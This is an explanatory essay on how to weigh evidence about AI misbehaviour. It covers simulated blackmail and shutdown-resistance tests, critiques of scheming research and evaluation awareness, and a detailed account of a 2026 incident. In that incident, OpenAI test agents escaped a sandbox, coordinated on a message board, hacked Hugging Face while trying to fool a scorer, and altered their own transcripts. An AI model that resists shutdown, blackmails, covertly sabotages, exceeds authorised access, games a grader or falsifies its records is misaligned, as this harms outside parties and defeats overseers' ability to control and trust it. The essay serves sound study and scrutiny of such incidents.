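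An experiment that changed the belief directly would be better evidence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to act on any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, partly so researchers could convince it that a test was real. Their first attempts to use this in safety tests failed because small models often already acted as if they believed the scenario. The question remains open for larger models, which may be harder to convince.

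### How "simulated" dropped out of the headlines

The chart was titled "Simulated Blackmail Rates Across Models". The BBC's headline in May and two Fortune headlines left out that the blackmail happened in a test. The first Fortune headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), made the engineer sound like a real person, though the summary underneath included the words "fictional test". The second, in June, was *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, although the article quotes the researchers as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

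Readers had to go past the headlines of these articles to learn that nobody had blackmailed a real engineer. A year later, coverage had become less accurate. Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, still mentions a fictional company but calls the test an "incident". By contrast, the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) classed a report of these tests as a hazard, not an incident.

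Experts can also blur the difference between a test result and a real-world incident. In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it, and he told the audience, "This has already happened." The event took place in a test. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that a person had instructed the chatbot to care about its goal.

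### The shutdown tests

The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. This behaviour looked like a survival instinct, and news of the result spread widely in 2025.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and gave a different explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't obey both. So the researchers varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

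| Version | Runs in which Gemini went straight to shutdown |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, with a threat to wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| No advance warning, but shutdown comes after the problems | 100% |

In the first row, the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving work or submitting answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two groups' percentages measure different things.

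The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival instinct. Such an instinct should have produced the most resistance when the model faced deletion, and the model shouldn't have accepted shutdown just because it had finished some maths problems. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. By the rule for zero cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

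The clearer version changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing at all. Some of the apparent resistance had been a misunderstanding about which command to use.

Palisade then ran its own tests with clearer instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for 13 models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A request to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions added that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

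The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clearer prompts and found that they worked less well than their own. Both groups therefore agree that wording greatly changes the result, but they disagree about the resistance that remains. Ambiguity explains the behavior of o3 and GPT-5 well. It explains Grok 4's less well, since an instruction that directly addressed the conflict had little effect, and the DeepMind researchers didn't test that model. Thorstad adds that Palisade's test was a single task in which no one could be hurt, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, so the study is weak evidence for predictions of catastrophe.

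An outsider has also rerun Palisade's code. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project in which a participant ran the test on o4-mini 100 times and saw resistance in about 15 per cent of runs. Palisade had reported 23.4 per cent from 1,000 runs. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in 20, so it could be due to chance or a small difference in the set-up, but the rerun shows that Palisade didn't invent the behaviour. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, there was no resistance in 100 runs, which rules out a rate near 15 per cent but not one of 2 per cent.

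Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed with it in the comments. One thought the original instructions were hardly ambiguous, since a pupil told to take a maths quiz but to give up the pen if asked wouldn't hide the pen. A researcher replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivially easy and the shutdown notice was dramatic, so a model could treat getting past the notice as the real puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Of the runs where it failed to comply, 33 per cent of those without the advance warning and 89 per cent of those with it included speculation that the notice might be part of the challenge.

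Another commenter made a stronger objection, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task has worked out that staying on is useful, which is the reasoning safety researchers have worried about for decades. Clear instructions stopped the behavior in this test, but nobody can write an instruction for every situation. The researchers accepted much of this. They said the test pointed to a real risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and denied only that it was good evidence of a model wanting to survive for its own sake.

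The ambiguity explanation fits the blackmail results less well. A third commenter quoted Anthropic's finding that most models still blackmailed when they had no stated goal and the replacement shared their priorities. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a drive to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Neither set of tests supports a headline saying that AI refuses to die. The shutdown tests support the claim that some models got round a shutdown when it conflicted with their task, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

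### Lessons from a chimp

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the wider research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals. They all work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no obvious reason to play down the risks. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many scientists thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove this with a chimp called Nim, counted Nim's signs systematically, watched the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

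Summerfield and colleagues see four weaknesses in research on scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, often has no proper comparison, lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes human motives. Their example of an anecdote is the well-known story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't see what other hints the model received.

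Their point about comparisons is the most useful for the shutdown dispute. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut down may be wavering in the same way, and it seems threatening because the subject is frightening. The DeepMind researchers made nearly the comparison this criticism calls for. They moved the shutdown to after the task, and the resistance disappeared.

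Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail test's story blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so the test can't show how often models would blackmail someone in practice. The researchers who ran the test say much the same. But the complaint about missing comparisons applies less here, because the study included runs without threats and reported rates instead of a single alarming transcript.

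Defenders of such tests reply that engineers look for worst cases on purpose. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the tests are worth running even though a scenario may need hundreds of revisions and barely resemble real use. This is right if the claim is only that a model can do something. One clear case of blackmail, however odd the scenario, disproves the claim that the model would never blackmail anyone.

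Summerfield and colleagues also respond to the argument that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They say people should judge evidence the same way however bad the outcome would be, or they will end up confirming what they already fear. A reader can accept this and still favour precautions, because a danger can be worth guarding against before it is proved. The researchers concede that AI, unlike chimps, improves quickly, and that waiting for every possible comparison could make a study useless by the time it appeared.

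Their paper also predates the discovery of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Those agents' actions fell far short of blackmail, but claims about undirected misbehaviour no longer depend only on experiments set in invented companies.

### Repeats in 2026

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four newer models. None of the models took a harmful action in 48 runs.

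This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The 48 runs covered four models, two scenarios and two prompt styles, with three runs of each combination. Each model therefore faced the blackmail scenario only six times, and six runs without blackmail are compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent. All 12 blackmail runs with the longer prompt style also hit a length limit before the model had finished. The model rejected blackmail in each unfinished response, but the run ended before it reached the point of acting.

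The paper suggests that the scenario had been public for so long that companies' training had taught models to refuse it. Anthropic confirmed something close to this for two of its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Haiku 4.5 was one of the four models in the 48 runs, so its clean result there is especially hard to interpret.

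heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved full marks on the test, and that the problem was "now considered solved". The news is good, but the report exaggerates it. Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that training on a test can hide a fault without removing it. Similarly, a pupil who has memorised last year's exam can get full marks without understanding the subject.

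The researchers think Claude's earlier training hadn't covered this kind of work well, so the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers also found methods that seemed to change more than the model's responses to the test. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. Those stories weren't about blackmail, so the model can't have improved by memorising the test.

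*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memorised tests by testing the same general claim on newer models from six companies in fresh scenarios. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that its managers had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 made a secret change in one of 20. Ten other models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs, although several overrode their instructions and told the team.

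With only twenty runs, Gemini's true rate of secret interference in that scenario could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The 200 clean runs limit the average rate across the ten models to about 1.5 per cent, but any one of them could have a rate of up to 14 per cent. Lynch and colleagues give another reason not to rank models on these figures. They had searched for failures and adjusted this scenario mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different scenario might have produced failures in a different model.

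Some of the same people ran the 2025 study, so this is a new test but not a reproduction. Anthropic also had an interest in how its competitors' models performed. But the researchers published the transcripts, so outsiders can check whether "secret interference" is a fair description. In a simulation they built, inspired by the MJ Rathbun case, Gemini kept a copy of its memory and hid this from its operator. This makes it more plausible that agents of that type can act against their operators, but it doesn't help determine whether Rathbun's operator ordered the attack.

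### When a model recognises the test

Like Volkswagen's cars, a language model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations may not know when it is being tested itself.

There is direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The suppression could have had other effects, so recognition may not account for the whole rise. Still, a reader who relied on the original zero would have been too optimistic about the model.

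Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous. Gemini's escape-room reasoning in the shutdown test is an example, since a model that thinks it has to beat a puzzle may break a rule it would otherwise follow. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some models misbehave in tests to give researchers what they seem to want. In its experiments, training models to be more eager to please also made them better at detecting signs of a test. That fits the argument but doesn't show that eagerness to please caused the blackmail in 2025.

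Checking whether a model mentions being tested is only a partial safeguard. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such remarks give only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down. Even frequent remarks can be hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the new sabotage scenario, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether suspicion made it behave better or worse.

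The closest AI equivalent to the road tests that caught Volkswagen is looking at what models do in ordinary use, as the people who searched the German wiki did. Ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but researchers can't set the conditions, repeat the run or count the times nothing happened.

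## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when some of the models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers. What the models did inside the sandbox is a test finding, but the break-in is an AI incident because it affected a company that had no part in the test.

The public learned about the incident in three main steps, on 16 July, 21 July and 26 August. A careful reader would have believed different things on each date, and some early beliefs turned out to be wrong.

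### 16 July: an intruder nobody could name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had got into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company had found no tampering with its public models and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had notified law enforcement.

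Readers had good reason to believe straight away that the break-in had happened. A company that stores other people's work loses trust by admitting to an intrusion, and it would be unlikely to ask the police to investigate one it had invented.

The evidence that an AI carried out the intrusion was good but less direct. Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", and that its logs held more than 17,000 events. Ordinary scripts can also produce thousands of actions, so the number alone is weak evidence of an AI. The company relied on its own analysis of the logs, much of it done by an AI model called GLM-5.2, and its post included no extracts that outsiders could examine.

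Hugging Face also didn't know which model the intruder had used. It suggested either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or a freely downloadable one that had none. Both guesses assumed that an attacker had chosen the model for the job. "Autonomous" described how the intrusion ran but left open who had started it, so it was sensible to wait before judging the third claim, that no person directed the AI. Many readers probably pictured a criminal gang, which was a reasonable guess but wrong.

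Commercial AI services had refused to analyse the attack data because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, and Hugging Face's post also advised other companies to keep a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face hosts many such models, so it had an interest in promoting them. That is a reason to be a little wary of the advice, but it has no bearing on whether anyone broke in.

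### 21 July: OpenAI names its own models

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called "an even more capable pre-release model". To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that normally block such work.

This attribution went strongly against OpenAI's interest, so readers could give it a lot of weight. OpenAI published the evidence for it only in its August technical report. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had been using in its own records. The match relied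 on records from both companies, so it is much better evidence than either company's word.

OpenAI's July announcement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true but easy to misread. OpenAI had noticed strange activity on its own systems, but it hadn't caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face's. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to the technical report, the alert that led to OpenAI's discovery didn't come until 19 July.

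The announcement also said that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and that "all evidence" suggested they were hyperfocused on solving the benchmark, though OpenAI called its findings preliminary. News stories repeated this motive for weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, for example, described the goal as stealing solutions. These stories all relied on OpenAI's account, so they added no independent evidence.

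OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed more over the next two weeks. On 28 July OpenAI added that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The next day Hugging Face published a technical account, which Fortune (2026) reported was 23 pages long. On 5 August OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been communicating through an improvised message board.

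### 26 August: two reports on one day

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page outside investigation. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The table shows what a careful reader could believe about each of the five claims at each date.

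| Claim | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Very likely, since the victim admitted it | Almost certain, since two companies agreed | Almost certain, with matching records |
| An AI did it | Likely, but no model identified | Very likely, on OpenAI's admission | Almost certain, with two models identified |
| No person directed the break-in | Unknown | Likely, but only on OpenAI's word | Very likely, since outsiders had read the agents' reasoning |
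| The harm was large | Some internal data and credentials; customers' data unclear | Still unclear | Deeper access than first reported, mostly on the two companies' word |
| It shows something about AI in general | Agents can carry out much of an intrusion | A developer's test can harm an outside company | Large numbers of agents can cooperate to get round rules, but how often is unknown |

OpenAI reported that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood did not assess the extent of the damage, so outsiders checked this better-documented harm less than any other part of the story.

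The technical report also moved the start of the incident back two months, to May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The main break-in followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

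By late August it was clear that OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the agents' behaviour before and hadn't understood what it meant. Someone who had read only the July announcement could have thought the behaviour was new.

### From one model to 700 agents

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published the day after OpenAI's admission, refers to one model in its headline and several in its first line. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts agents instead of models. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

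These figures conflict less than they seem to. A model is a trained system, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was right in July that two models were responsible, but a reader who imagined two programs would have badly underestimated the scale. Hugging Face's first post gave a better sense of the scale because it described a swarm.

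The larger number matters because the agents appear to have worked together. According to METR, they handed out assignments, passed on notes when their time was running out and recruited others for risky experiments. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But they warn that the AI they used to summarise the records may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

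### Why the agents did it

The two August reports give different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI maintained its July explanation that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a target program using one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. They then spent days looking for ways to make a false success look real. They turned to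 Hugging Face for information about the scorer, hoping to find records of earlier test runs.

The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

That sequence is the best evidence for METR's explanation, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to break into a company to steal them. The investigators also had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 per cent were mainly after the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly after solutions or other agents' records. When it could assign each agent several motives, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

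The two explanations overlap a great deal, since they apply to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents. An agent that wanted another agent's record might have been looking for a solution or for a hint about how the scorer had treated it. METR says that the two motives were often ambiguous and that nobody had time to check the classifications closely. The 100 agents also all joined within about an hour, so they may not represent those that started the attack or joined it later. The claim that the agents went to Hugging Face only to steal answers is very probably wrong, but the number of agents with each main motive is much less certain.

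A reader in July could not have discovered any of this. A sensible reader would have believed OpenAI about whose agents they were, which the company could establish from records, but would have been less confident in its explanation of the agents' motive, because that required reading a vast amount of material that nobody had yet read.

### Three people, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

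OpenAI had planned on a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more on request. They then tested how complete this set was by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. At first they could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

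OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators matched 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely agent. This is a strong check on whether the set was nearly complete, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's assurance. It works only for agents that used this board, and the investigators know that some agents communicated elsewhere.

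The investigators' conclusions changed as the evidence grew. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, and that agents had successfully altered some of the transcripts. If they had published after the first two days, their report would have carried the same names and the same claim to independence but missed one of its most important findings.

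OpenAI, the company under investigation, also set the limits of the inquiry. It agreed with METR on seven questions, including which models took part, what their instructions were, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed. This was a fair question, and the benchmark had contributed. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, since other people had designed the benchmark.

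The investigation covered an agreed period, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier behaviour in training and the days after 13 July, when agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, so their work can't be taken to confirm everything in it.

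In late July, METR had described what a proper investigation would need. Readers can compare The Decoder's summary of that list with what the investigators received.

| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had shut down the main model |
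| Searches of training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

The first two rows are enough for a good account of what the agents did and wrote. Without the last two, nobody outside OpenAI could test why the models behaved this way or whether they would do so again under other conditions.

### Records the agents could alter

The agents worked out how to falsify their transcripts to deceive a scorer they imagined was reading them. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. The search missed some known cases, so the true figure is probably higher.

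All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough alteration would be undetectable. They argue that agents are unlikely to have gone from crude tests to perfect forgeries without leaving some partly successful attempts behind. This isn't proof, but it is a sensible argument because people and programs usually develop a technique gradually.

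Some agents also tried to erase existing records. The investigators saw no successful attempts up to 13 July. After that date the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some succeeded. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had probably become able to edit it. The later events that OpenAI left out of scope could therefore have affected how reliable the evidence within the scope was.

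The two August reports appear to contradict each other. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the successful attempts. Neither report explains the difference.

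The main findings don't depend on the altered entries. The message board shows the agents planning the attack, the transcripts contain their reasoning, and Hugging Face found traces of the same activity on its own servers. A forger would have had to change all three consistently. The alterations are more worrying for future cases where the only evidence is one transcript.

### Using a suspect to examine the evidence

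Three investigators couldn't read the 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were longer than a shelf of books. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, label behaviour and write more than a thousand pages of summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators warned that relying on it could weaken their findings.

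METR's account of the investigators' worries begins with simple mistakes by analysis agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI also tended to be biased toward the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. The first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the AI review the case, its response was that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

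The third worry is that the AI may have deliberately deceived the investigators. They caught no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have. A member of the inquiry wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect the AI to sabotage their work and had understood the overall story and many of the agents' reasons. The same person expected such investigations to get harder.

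These problems matter more for some findings than others. The investigators could count messages with simple searches and read quotations themselves, but judgements about motive and claims that a behaviour hardly ever occurred depend far more on the AI. If GPT-5.6 Sol interprets other agents' behaviour too charitably, the reported rate of deception is more likely to be too low than too high. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check. Hugging Face did use a different company's model on its own logs, so the basic account of the intrusion doesn't rest on GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

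### How independent was the investigation?

An independent investigation is an inquiry into one event by people who did not cause it and do not answer to those who did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had no part in the incident and did not work for OpenAI. But OpenAI decided what they could see, chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than a hundred, and they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

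The investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and free use of its models, so critics argued that the investigation was not truly independent. They thought OpenAI had won praise for inviting outsiders in but had not accepted the scrutiny of a fully independent inquiry. They objected to OpenAI's terms and thought the investigators had done good work within them.

METR had conceded part of this in a footnote. Its work relies on good relations with companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they noted.

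Pressure of this kind is more likely to soften the wording or keep a topic out than to put false statements into a report that three named people have signed. The report's thanks to OpenAI for being forthcoming therefore deserve less weight than its findings about the agents. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, reported altered transcripts and listed what they had not been able to examine. If OpenAI had used its powers to remove everything awkward, it would probably have removed these passages.

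The OpenAI inquiry differed from an air crash investigation in that the company directed the outsiders who took part. In the United States, a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates air crashes. It can demand records by law, takes charge of the flight recorders, and decides what its final report will say. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually take part because the board needs their knowledge, but the board directs their work.

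The comparison with air accident investigations has limits. A full one often takes a year or more, while METR and Redwood published within seven weeks of the break-in. METR's own proposal, as The Decoder described it, allowed for quick, narrow inquiries to establish basic facts before longer ones. This investigation did well as a quick first inquiry, but the public lacked a longer one run by a body that could insist on seeing records of events after 13 July. AI investigators may also have to check whether the system altered the records of its own actions, a problem air accident boards rarely face.

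### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Fatimah's story and many others reported that OpenAI said its models "went rogue". OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue" in its 21 July announcement, where it called the event a security incident, and its chief executive didn't use it in the statement that Fatimah quoted. Readers could easily have mistaken the journalists' wording for an admission by OpenAI.

People who object to the word "rogue" point out that OpenAI had told the models to hack. The test pushes models towards advanced attacks, OpenAI had lowered their tendency to refuse, and the filters that block dangerous requests were off. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded cheating during training. On this view, the models did roughly what OpenAI had prepared them to do, and the failure was OpenAI's.

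All of those facts are correct and help explain the behaviour. But permission to attack one target doesn't extend to others, just as a firm that hires someone to test its own locks hasn't authorised a break-in next door. METR reports that the instructions made clear an agent should use only one particular weakness in its assigned target and would fail if it did anything else. As Forlini noted, OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, so readers have to rely on the investigators' description.

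The agents' reasoning supports that description. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack took part in the attack.

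These remarks are better evidence than the confessions models produce when an angry user questions them afterwards. The agents wrote the remarks before or while acting, and many seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. The agents saw the limit, described it correctly and went past it, which is enough to judge this incident without settling whether a model "knows" anything in the human sense.

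METR found no agent that had concluded the break-in was an intended part of the task, but it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. Finding no cases in 30 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, and finding none in 10 is compatible with a rate of up to about 26 per cent. So some of the 700 agents may have misunderstood what OpenAI allowed, but it is very unlikely that most did.

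A later and much wider search, covering all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, found no agent that had tried to warn a person. Between three and six had considered it. One had noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

Most of the argument over "rogue" is therefore about what the word means. It fits if it means that the agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, but not if it suggests that they had turned against their makers or wanted freedom for its own sake. The evidence suggests otherwise, because almost everything they did was aimed at getting a passing score on a test. People on both sides can accept the same facts about the instructions, the missing safeguards and the agents' reasoning. A headline such as "AI agents broke into a company to cheat on a hacking test" would have given readers most of those facts without using the disputed word.

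It is still unclear how likely the models are to behave this way in OpenAI's products. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in those products can reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. This figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, on a measure it designed after the incident. If the figure is right, the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI tests its models than of what customers are likely to see. METR thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

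### Was it publicity?

Some people suspected that OpenAI was advertising, and its July announcement offers some support for this. In it, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", mentioned a model more capable than the one it was selling, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its hacking tools, none of which was necessary for an apology.

The announcement can't have been only an advertisement, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in first. To stage the incident, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face to take part and to mislead law enforcement. An advertisement would also be unlikely to feature hundreds of agents wasting days on a scorer check that didn't exist.

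Hugging Face's role also explains the timing of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. By 20 July, Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records and was talking to OpenAI's staff. The truth was likely to come out soon whatever OpenAI did, so there is no need to assume a marketing plan. For the same reason, OpenAI deserves less credit for candour than if it had revealed something nobody else could have found. It had not told the public about its agents' activity on a German wiki before outsiders discovered it that September.

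OpenAI then disabled the test, stopped all training and use of the main model, and locked the model away, which disrupted its own work. Its technical report discloses that staff dismissed the June alert and that OpenAI resumed the hacking tests within days of the July outage. But the report could have revealed more. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account and noted that it included none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat conference.

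The dispute over publicity mixes a question of fact with one of motive. The break-in happened, and OpenAI took the opportunity to promote its products. Only people inside the company could know whether it also welcomed the attention, and the answer wouldn't change what happened to Hugging Face.

### Other disclosures, and the number of runs

Similar cases made the Hugging Face incident easier to believe. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a separate case a day earlier, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted on GitHub. Anthropic reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's summary in The Decoder. METR's discussion of improvised message boards refers readers to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by another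 company's agents during hacking tests.

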